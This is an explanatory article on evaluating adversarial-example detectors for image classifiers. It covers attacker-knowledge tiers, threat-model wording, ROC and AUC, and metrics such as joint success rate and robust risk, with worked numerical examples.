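# How to evaluate adversarial example detectors: attacker knowledge and metrics

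## What a detector does and what an evaluation has to measure

An adversarial example detector is a program that works alongside a machine-learning classifier and rejects inputs that someone seems to have altered to cause a wrong answer. Researchers began publishing many such detectors around 2016 and 2017, and new ones still appear. *GraphRectify* (2026) presents a way to transfer a detector built around one neural network to another. A detector is harder to evaluate than an ordinary classifier because the inputs it must catch come from an opponent who can change tactics. Its error rate on a fixed set of test images may be a poor guide to how it will handle the next attack.

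Most of this research deals with images. The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. It returns a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability is its answer.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added faint noise computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Both percentages appear in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image.) A person sees no difference between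 the two pictures. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Such a small change can matter because the input contains so many numbers. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so shifting each by 8/255, or about 0.03, moves the sum by about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

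A clean input is one that nobody has altered to attack the system. An adversarial example is an input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a stated distance ε, called the perturbation budget, of a clean input x. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the perturbation budget as part of the definition of the attacker. They specify a set of allowed changes for each input, and a claim of robustness covers only that set.

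Most papers use one of two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A less common distance, L0, counts the pixels that differ. L∞ and L2 can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of such an image from black to white gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8. A value of ε therefore means little unless the paper gives both the distance and the pixel scale, since some authors write 8 for what others write as 8/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*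 that neither distance tracks human vision exactly.

Evaluators use these distances in two ways. Some fix ε and report how often the attack succeeds within it. Others let the attack search for the nearest adversarial example and report the average distance. With the second method, a defence that only slightly increases the average distance can show an improvement even though the attack succeeds on every image.

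### From correct classification to rejection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues tried this with adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The method helps, but correct classification remains difficult. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the robust classifiers compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly label 82% to 94% of clean images, but 27% to 64% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

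Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls detection the "seemingly easier task" compared with correct classification. A detector does not have to recognise that a picture shows a panda; it only has to detect that something is wrong with the picture, and in many applications the system can then pass it to a person. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, divide defences into those that try to classify the altered input correctly and detectors that try to reject it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, explain that researchers turned to detection because earlier defences had failed to classify such inputs correctly.

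Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study covers ten detectors with varied designs. Three train a second neural network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Three use principal component analysis, a technique that rewrites data as a weighted sum of standard patterns, and look for unusual weights or discard the less important patterns. Two apply other statistical tests, such as checking whether the network's internal response to an image resembles its responses to training images with the same label. One blurs the image before classification. The last runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies.

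### The classifier, the detector and the four outcomes

All of these fit one description. Let F be the classifier and D the detector. For an input x, F produces a label and D produces a detector score D(x), which is higher the more suspicious the input. The system rejects x if D(x) is above a threshold τ chosen by the designer; otherwise it accepts x and outputs F's label. Some detectors, such as those that estimate how familiar an input is, reject low scores instead, but reversing the sign of the score brings them into the same form. F and D may also share one network. For example, the classifier can have an extra label meaning "adversarial", and the system rejects any input that gets that label.

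An attacked input can then end in any of four ways.

| | D accepts the input | D rejects the input |
|---|---|---|
| F's label is right | The system gives the right answer | The system gives no answer |
| F's label is wrong | The system gives a wrong answer: the attack succeeds | The system gives no answer: the detector has stopped the attack |

An attacker who wants a wrong answer succeeds only in the lower left cell. Tramèr likewise counts either a rejection or a correct label on an altered input as safe. He also requires the system to label the clean version correctly, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

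The attacker must therefore fool F and get past D with the same alteration, and these goals can conflict. D may detect a change large enough to fool F, yet accept one that leaves the label unchanged. Counting only wrong labels, or only acceptances, overstates the attacker's success whenever some inputs meet one condition but not the other.

### Moving the threshold

A detector's designers also have to consider clean inputs, because rejecting one turns away an honest user. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. *ROC Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry by Flach (2016), lists scores for ten positive and ten negative examples, which are enough to show this trade-off. Here the positives stand for adversarial examples, all of which fool F, and the negatives stand for clean inputs.

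| Inputs | Detector scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ten adversarial examples | 0.98, 0.93, 0.87, 0.84, 0.73, 0.67, 0.57, 0.43, 0.34, 0.18 |
| Ten clean inputs | 0.79, 0.62, 0.54, 0.48, 0.37, 0.28, 0.24, 0.12, 0.09, 0.03 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector rejects seven of the ten adversarial examples and three of the ten clean inputs. Its detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, which is 70%. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it rejects, which is 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 makes the detector accept one more adversarial example and two more clean inputs, so the TPR falls to 60% and the FPR to 10%. Other thresholds give other combinations of TPR and FPR.

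| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 70% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where the detector rejects nothing and ends at the corner where it rejects everything. One can draw it without looking at the thresholds, by going down the combined list of twenty scores from the top and stepping up for each adversarial example and right for each clean input. A detector in use has one threshold, and the corresponding point on the curve is called its operating point.

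The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. The twenty scores form 100 such pairs. Four adversarial examples score above the clean input at 0.79, six above the one at 0.62, seven above the one at 0.54, and so on. The counts add up to 80 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. A detector that scored every adversarial example above every clean input would have an AUC of 1, and one that gave every input the same score would have an AUC of 0.5.

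Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor substitute for the two rates. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, a detector that catches 20% of the attacks and never rejects a clean input is 60% accurate. A detector that catches every attack but rejects 80% of the clean inputs is also 60% accurate, but hardly anyone could use it. Carlini and Wagner made this point in 2017 and recommended reporting both rates and preferably the ROC curve.

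The clean row of scores depends on the detector and the data, while the adversarial row also depends on the attack. A different attack on the same detector would replace all ten adversarial scores. The false-positive rate at a given threshold would stay the same, but the detection rate and the AUC could change completely, so they mean little unless the author says which attack produced the examples.

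### The attacks that recur

Much of the testing in this literature uses four attacks. All four use gradients, which measure how the classifier's output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In their basic form, the attacks target only the classifier F.

- Fast gradient sign, from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It is fast and makes no attempt to find the smallest change.
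- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, picks out the pixels with most influence on the label and changes only those, on average 4.02% of the input in the original experiments.
- Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small gradient-sign steps and after each one brings the image back inside the budget. Evaluators often run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues proposed it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone.
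- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the pair's 2016 paper, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Its L2 version minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ penalises any image on which the chosen label does not yet lead, and a search over c balances the two terms. A further setting, κ, demands a wider lead and so yields examples that the classifier gets wrong with more confidence.

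### The problem, and three choices

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Nine years later, *GraphRectify* still warns that seemingly reliable detectors often fail against attacks that take them into account.

An evaluator has to make three choices before a detector's results mean anything. The first is what the attacker knows, which can range from not knowing that D exists to knowing every parameter in it. The second is what counts as a successful attack, which determines which of the four outcomes to count and over which inputs. The third is which metric to report. For Flach's twenty scores, a designer could truthfully report an AUC of 0.80, a detection rate of 90%, or a detection rate of 40% with no false positives, all for the same detector and the same attack.

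## Deciding what the attacker knows

An attacker who does not know that a detector exists will attack only the classifier, while one with a copy of the detector can look for alterations that get past both. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's attacks on handwritten digits and none of the fully informed attacker's. Most work on detectors uses the three tiers of attacker knowledge set out in that study.

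### The three tiers

A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, including its trained parameters, but does not know that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's type and training method, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows both the classifier and the detector completely.

| What the attacker has | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
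|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's parameters | Yes | Yes, if the detector is a separate model | Yes |
| Awareness of the detector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detector's design and training method | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detector's training data | No | No, but can collect similar data | Yes |
| Detector's parameters and threshold | No | No | Yes |

Carlini and Wagner include the detector's parameters in their definition of perfect knowledge but don't mention its training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues add the training data, which matters when a detector compares each new input with stored training images, because those images are part of the detector.

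With zero knowledge, the attacker runs an ordinary attack on the classifier F and submits the result. With perfect knowledge, the attacker writes a new loss function that accounts for both fooling F and getting a low score from the detector D, then searches for an image that does both.

The limited-knowledge attacker cannot compute D's score and so builds a substitute. The attacker collects a separate training set of similar size and quality, trains a detector on it in the same way, and attacks that detector with full knowledge of its parameters. The attacker then submits the resulting images to the real system. The method relies on transferability, meaning that an adversarial example that fools one network often fools another, even one trained on different data.

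The limited-knowledge attacker's access to the classifier F depends on whether the detector D is a separate model. If it is, Carlini and Wagner let this attacker have F's parameters, because they want to measure how much security D adds. If a single network both classifies and detects, revealing the classifier's parameters would also reveal the detector's, so they withhold the network's parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they also attack the undefended classifier without using its parameters.

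The tiers do not specify whether the attacker can send trial inputs to the finished system and see which ones it rejects. An attacker who can do this may learn a lot about D without seeing its parameters, so the evaluator has to decide separately whether to allow it.

### Where the tiers came from

Carlini and Wagner credit all three tiers to earlier work, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) sets out only two attack scenarios, perfect knowledge and limited knowledge. It studies classifiers that themselves pick out malicious inputs, such as PDF files that carry malware, so there is no separate detector that the attacker could be unaware of.

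Their perfect-knowledge attacker knows which features the classifier measures in a file, what type of classifier it is, and the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker gathers a surrogate dataset from the same kind of source, for example by intercepting network traffic, and trains a surrogate classifier on it. If the attacker can see the real classifier's decisions, they use those decisions instead of the true labels to label the surrogate data, which should make the surrogate classifier match the real one more closely.

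Related papers mostly kept to these two settings, perfect and limited knowledge. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) allows any degree of attacker knowledge, from none to complete, but describes perfect knowledge as the typical assumption and adds a limited-knowledge setting. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) also names perfect and limited knowledge as the two main settings.

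In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) ranked five attacks on Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, by how much the attacker knows. The two lowest-ranked attacks use no knowledge of Drebin. One submits malware unchanged, and the other runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code. Neither represents an attacker who knows a classifier well but is unaware of the detector beside it.

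The zero-knowledge tier, as detector researchers use it, therefore seems to be Carlini and Wagner's own addition. Even the weaker attacker in Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper knows what kind of system it is attacking. Later authors have also credited Biggio and colleagues with the tier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites the 2013 paper for the term "zero-knowledge". *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) cites both papers for a threat model that has zero and perfect knowledge but leaves out limited knowledge.

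### The order of the tests

An attacker can always ignore part of what they know, which puts the tiers in a logical order. Fix the classifier, the detector, its threshold and the perturbation budget, and let S be the success rate of the best possible attack at each tier. If all three attackers have the same access to the classifier, then

S(zero) ≤ S(limited) ≤ S(perfect).

An attack that succeeds at one tier of knowledge also counts against the detector at every higher tier, because a better-informed attacker can copy it. If an unaware attacker succeeds on 40% of images, a better-informed one can succeed on at least 40%. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner start with the zero-knowledge test and treat a detector that fails it as failing all three tests.

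If no attack with perfect knowledge can succeed, then no attack with less knowledge can either. But an evaluator rarely knows S(perfect), the success rate of the best possible attack with perfect knowledge, because trying a few attacks gives only a lower bound on it.

A badly designed perfect-knowledge attack can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the detector's strength. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that attacks follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker may find them by querying the system or choosing a different loss function.

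According to Carlini and Wagner, the limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded.

| Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The detector fails at every tier |
| Fails | Succeeds | Run the limited-knowledge test |
| Fails | Fails | The detector passes every tier, but only if the perfect-knowledge attack was a true worst case |
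| Succeeds | Fails | The perfect-knowledge attack is faulty, because its author could have copied the simpler one |

The limited-knowledge test shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the detector's parameters secret. If attacks built against a substitute detector fool the real one almost as often as attacks built against it directly, secrecy adds little protection.

### The dispute over zero knowledge

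In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They consider passing such a test a bare minimum that does not show how a detector will handle other attacks. Carlini and Wagner had included an unaware attacker in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that the pair regret not making this explicit, and discourage later authors from citing the 2017 study to support such tests.

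Robustness means that no attack within the stated limits works. Researchers developed and tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so it is not surprising when those attacks fail against a new one.

A claim made under a zero-knowledge threat model is also hard to refute. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. If the designers assumed an attacker who is unaware of the detector, then an aware attacker who evades it every time has not, strictly speaking, disproved their claim, because it covers only unaware attackers.

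The best argument for testing weaker attackers is that deployed systems are more likely to face them. Demontis and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to obtain a classifier's trained parameters. They still test perfect knowledge because it gives an upper bound on the damage and a reference point for the other results. Biggio and Roli (2017) use perfect knowledge in the same way in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field. This upper bound can be far above the damage that a typical attacker does.

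Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what typical attackers do. They obtained records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

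The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 of them, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. The researchers saw little resemblance to attacks that use gradients, although they concede that they cannot be certain. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides for a 2023 conference about whether real attackers compute gradients. The sample also excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because it contains only pages with uncertain scores and such a page would have received a confident one.

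Two contests gave similar results. In a 2020 malware competition, entrants could submit files to a set of detectors but saw only the scores returned. The winning team hid each malicious program inside another program, and every sample got past every detector. In a phishing competition the following year, four teams got ten pages past all seven detectors. The top three teams relied on their knowledge of web pages, and the winners needed only 320 queries.

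More recent work makes similar points about particular kinds of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders have no access to the gradients of programs that monitor networks for break-ins and cannot readily query them, so blind changes that require no knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. Researchers had reported that black-box attacks on image classifiers achieved success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against real commercial cloud services and traced the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

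An attacker without gradients can still use trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how one could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best, and repeat.

Most of this evidence concerns attackers who lack the system's parameters but may still know that the system exists. A phisher who blurs a logo presumably expects software to read it. The contest entrants knew that they were facing detectors and received scores from them. Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has four layers of defence, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked the message. The spammer in their example still knows that the filter is there and tries to evade it. These cases support testing a limited-knowledge attacker, perhaps one who can also send queries, but they give little reason to test a zero-knowledge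 attacker.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper distinguished a defence that holds against an attacker who can only make queries from one that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. The reviewer considered only the first setting reasonable, and Apruzzese and colleagues called the observation legitimate. They object when reviewers reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge. They also accept that researchers should test defences against attackers with perfect knowledge, while companies with limited budgets may deal with more common threats first.

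The zero-knowledge test is still useful as a quick first check, since only detectors that pass it need harder tests.

### What a defender may keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography dating from 1883, the designer of a secure system should assume that the enemy knows how it works. A cipher's key may be secret, but its security should not depend on hiding the method. Relying on a hidden method is known as security through obscurity. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples, and they consider it unreasonable to treat the defence algorithm as secret even when the attacker has no access to the model's parameters.

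Carlini and colleagues still let a defender hide some information under two conditions. The secret must be replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

Fresh randomness meets both conditions. If a detector adds new random noise to every input before scoring it, the attacker may know the noise distribution but cannot know the next draw. Each draw replaces the one before, and the attacker learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

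Adding a fixed secret vector to a classifier's outputs fails as a defense if the attacker has a copy of the classifier, because a single query reveals the vector. Suppose the classifier has three outputs, and the defender picks three random numbers once and adds them to every answer. The attacker calculates that an image should give (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), but the protected system returns (2.3, −1.4, 0.6). Subtracting the first from the second gives the secret, (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), which the attacker can then remove from every later answer.

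A detector's trained parameters may not be a good secret by the same standard. The defender can train a new detector after a leak, but attacks on the old one may work on its replacement because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker who can submit inputs may also use the detector's decisions to train a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues described for classifiers. A designer who relies on hidden parameters therefore needs to use the limited-knowledge test to show that hiding them helps.

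### Labels that mislead

Many authors describe the attacker's knowledge with the terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box". Roughly, a white-box attacker can see inside the system and a black-box attacker cannot. Adding a detector makes these terms ambiguous, because the attacker may be able to see inside the classifier but know nothing about the detector.

Alam and colleagues call the zero-knowledge attacker "black-box". Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) call the same attacker "grey-box" in *Gradient Similarity*. Aldahdooh and colleagues define a white-box attack as one where the attacker has detailed knowledge of the classifier, and they describe knowledge of the detector on a separate scale, so a zero-knowledge attack can be white-box under their definition.

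| Source | Label that fits an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector |
|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | Black-box |
| Dhaliwal and Shintre | Grey-box |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | White-box, by their definition |

The white-box label is the most likely to make a detector look stronger than it is. A researcher can use the classifier's gradients to attack it, make no attempt to evade the detector, and truthfully report a high detection rate against white-box attacks. Many readers would assume that this was a perfect-knowledge test.

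Papers also differ on what an attacker with limited knowledge knows. Carlini and Wagner call such an attack black-box even when the attacker has all of the classifier's parameters, while Dhaliwal and Shintre use the term for an attacker who lacks them.

In detector research, a "zero-knowledge" attacker usually has the whole classifier. Biggio and Roli's survey instead uses the term for an attacker who has no substantial knowledge of the classifier but can send it queries and see the answers. They point out that even this attacker knows something. For example, anyone attacking a network that recognises animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

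These inconsistencies extend well beyond detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Some authors included the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, while others left it out. One paper used "gray-box" for much the same attacker that another called white-box. One group wrote in a single sentence that its attacker had no access to the model and that the attacker could access it through its public interface.

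### Wording for a threat-model statement

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms. Authors should instead state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and exactly what access the attacker has. If the attacker can send queries, authors should say whether the system returns only a label or also a score. *SoK* (2024), a framework for describing what attackers know, extends the list to data, computing resources, code and training settings.

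For a system with a detector, a perfect-knowledge statement could read:

> The attacker knows the classifier completely, including its trained parameters. The attacker also knows how our detector works and how we trained it, and has its trained parameters, threshold and training data. The attacker may send the complete system any number of inputs, and sees the label, the detector score and the decision to accept or reject for each one. We keep secret only the random noise that the detector draws anew for each input, and the attacker knows the distribution of that noise.

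A detector without randomness needs only the first four words of the last sentence's claim: "We keep nothing secret." For limited knowledge, the middle of the statement changes:

> The attacker knows how our detector works and how we trained it, but does not have its trained parameters, threshold or exact training data. The attacker can collect 50,000 images from the same source and train a substitute detector. The attacker may send the complete system up to 1,000 inputs, and sees only a label or a rejection for each.

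The numbers are examples, and an evaluator should replace them with limits that suit the application. If the attacker cannot send queries at all, the statement should say so and give the reason. A zero-knowledge result needs a plainer warning:

In one test, the attacker knows the classifier completely but does not know that a detector exists. We use this test only to screen out weak detectors. Passing it is not evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the detector.

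## Counting an attack as successful only when it fools classifier and detector together

Malinin and Gales (2019) pointed out in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that earlier studies measured misclassification and detection separately, although an attack on a deployed system has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The joint success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts at a stated threshold.

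### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, the classifier correctly labels 1,000 clean images. Attacks A and B each produce one altered version of every image, within the same perturbation budget.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that the classifier gets wrong | 700 | 500 |
| Wrongly labelled images that the detector rejects | 630 | 200 |
| Wrongly labelled images that the detector accepts | 70 | 300 |
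| Joint success rate | 7% | 30% |

Attack A fools the classifier 70% of the time and attack B 50%, so A is stronger if only misclassification counts. Against the classifier and detector together, B succeeds 30% of the time and A only 7%. An evaluator who chose A because it did best against the classifier alone would underestimate how often the complete system can be fooled.

Evading the detector alone should not count as success either. If the detector rejects 5% of clean images, an "attack" that changes nothing gets past it 95% of the time but never causes a wrong label.

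The classifier's error rate and the detector's acceptance rate are not enough to determine the joint success rate. Suppose the detector also rejects 100 of A's 300 failed attempts, so it accepts 270 of the 1,000 altered images. A reader who knows only that the classifier got 70% wrong and the detector accepted 27% can work out only that the joint success rate is between 0% and 27%. To find the actual rate of 7%, the evaluator has to record both outcomes for each image.

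### Which attempts a detection rate covers

Attack A's detection rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The detector rejects 730 of all 1,000 attempts, or 73%, including those 100 rejected failures. It rejects 630 of the 700 attempts that fooled the classifier, or 90%.

The 90% figure is the right measure of protection against wrong answers because only those 700 images could have caused one. Combined with the misclassification rate, it also gives the correct attack success rate, 70% × (1 − 90%) = 7%. Using 73% instead would wrongly give 18.9%.

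The 73% figure is legitimate as an alarm rate, as long as the paper states that it covers all attempts. An operator who wants to notice attacks, perhaps to block an account, benefits from rejecting failed attempts too.

Including failed attacks can raise or lower the detection rate. If the detector had rejected all 300 of A's failed attempts, its detection rate over all attempts would have been 93%, with the same 70 attacks getting through. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) consider the detection rate insufficient by itself because a detector doesn't need to catch an attack that failed anyway.

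A detection rate measured only on examples that fool the classifier should be reported with the misclassification rate, because the joint success rate depends on both. If the detector catches 90% of those examples, an attack that fools the classifier on every image has a joint success rate of 10%, while one that fools it on 1% of images has a joint success rate of 0.1%.

### The published measures

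Several groups have defined measures that combine the two conditions. In the formulas below, x is a clean input with true label y, x′ is its attacked version, N is the number of test inputs, and # means "the number of inputs for which". The system accepts x′ if D(x′) ≤ τ.

Qin and colleagues call their measure the undetected rate:

undetected rate = #{F(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) ≤ τ} / N.

For a targeted attack, F(x′) must equal the label the attacker chose. The detector redraws each image from the network's internal description of it and rejects the image if the two differ too much. The threshold is set to reject 5% of clean validation images, and the attack's success rate against the classifier and its undetected rate are reported side by side. These results are for MNIST and a capsule network, which represents an object's pose as well as its class.

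| Attack | Classifier fooled | Classifier fooled and attack undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, untargeted | 11% | 0% |
| PGD, untargeted | 99% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100% | 19% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 99% | 2% |

The two zeros have different causes. Most of the fast gradient sign attacks failed to fool the classifier, whereas nearly all the PGD attacks fooled it but the detector caught them. In the last two rows, the same attack method fooled both classifier and detector 19% of the time when any wrong label would do, but 2% of the time when the label was fixed in advance, so a paper must state the attacker's goal.

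Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, use the formula for the untargeted undetected rate and call the result the error. They pair it with an accuracy on clean inputs:

accuracy = #{F(x) = y and D(x) ≤ τ} / N.

Rejecting a clean input lowers this accuracy. A stricter threshold therefore reduces both the error and the accuracy, and Yin and colleagues plot one against the other. A robust classifier with no detector is a single point on the same plot. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry and colleagues has 87.35% accuracy and 53.11% error for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

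Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, report SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector when the detector's false-positive rate is N%, meaning that it rejects N% of clean inputs. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the classifier gave the target label every time and the detector caught 6% of the attacks, or that the classifier gave the target label 94% of the time and the detector caught none. Bryniarski and colleagues chose 5% because many earlier papers had used it, and 50% as an extreme case, since a detector that rejects half of all clean inputs also halves the system's accuracy.

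Malinin and Gales introduced the name "joint success rate", but they report it at an unusual threshold, the equal-error point, where the share of attacks that succeed equals the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. In Flach's twenty scores, where every adversarial example fools the classifier, both shares are 30% at a threshold of 0.50.

Using the equal-error point allows results to be reported as a single number, but it fixes a threshold that nobody may want. On CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales report a joint success rate of 0.25 for their own method after 1,000 attack steps, compared with 0.5 for rival methods. At that point, their detector also rejects a quarter of clean inputs, and the rival detectors reject half. These figures rank the methods fairly, but they don't estimate how often an attack would succeed at a 5% false-positive rate.

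Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, change the denominator. Their method, CCAT, trains a network to give low confidence to altered images and then rejects any image with low confidence. Their confidence-thresholded robust error is

#{some allowed version of x is accepted and mislabelled} / #{some allowed version of x is accepted}.

The allowed versions include x itself. An input drops out of the calculation only if the detector rejects every version of it that the evaluator tries. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean inputs, which keeps nearly all of those inputs in the denominator. They consider a higher rate unacceptable, so they do not report the AUC.

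Tramèr's robust risk with detection counts failures on clean and attacked inputs together:

robust risk = #{F(x) ≠ y, or D(x) > τ, or some allowed x′ has F(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) ≤ τ} / N.

An input counts once, however many of these conditions it meets. This is also the quantity in Tramèr's theorem relating detectors to robust classifiers.

### The same results under each measure

To compare the measures, suppose that the 1,000 images in the worked example come from a test set of 1,100, and that the classifier mislabels the other 100. With no attack, the detector rejects 55 images (5% of the set), of which 50 are correctly labelled and 5 are mislabelled. Attack B does not alter the mislabelled images. Of its 300 successes, 10 are on images whose clean versions the detector rejects. For the other 45 images rejected when clean, the evaluator finds no version that the detector accepts.

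| Measure | Calculation | With attack B | If the detector rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint success rate over correctly labelled images | 300 / 1,000 | 30.0% | 0% |
| Undetected rate, or Yin and colleagues' error | (300 + 95) / 1,100 | 35.9% | 0% |
| Confidence-thresholded robust error | (300 + 95) / 1,055 | 37.4% | 0 / 0, undefined |
| Robust risk with detection | (100 + 50 + 290) / 1,100 | 40.0% | 100% |

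The same classifier, detector and attack give results from 30% to 40% depending on the metric, so a ranking that compares one paper's undetected rate with another's robust risk means little.

As the last column shows, a more serious problem is that a detector that rejects everything gets a perfect score on the first two measures. Only robust risk with detection rules this out by itself. For the other measures, Qin and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues fix the false-positive rate in advance, and evaluators using SR@N must do the same. Yin and colleagues report accuracy on clean inputs, which would be 0% for a detector that rejects everything.

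A drawback of robust risk is that it gives a rejected clean image the same weight as a successful attack. The 440 failures in the example are 100 images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, 50 other clean images that the detector rejected, and 290 images on which the attack succeeded. A company with thousands of honest users for every attacker will care far more about the 50 rejected images than a company with thousands of attackers for every honest user. Reporting the three counts separately lets readers apply their own weights.

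The formula also gives a detector no credit for rejecting a clean image that the classifier would have mislabelled. That rejection is useful in many applications because it replaces a wrong answer with no answer.

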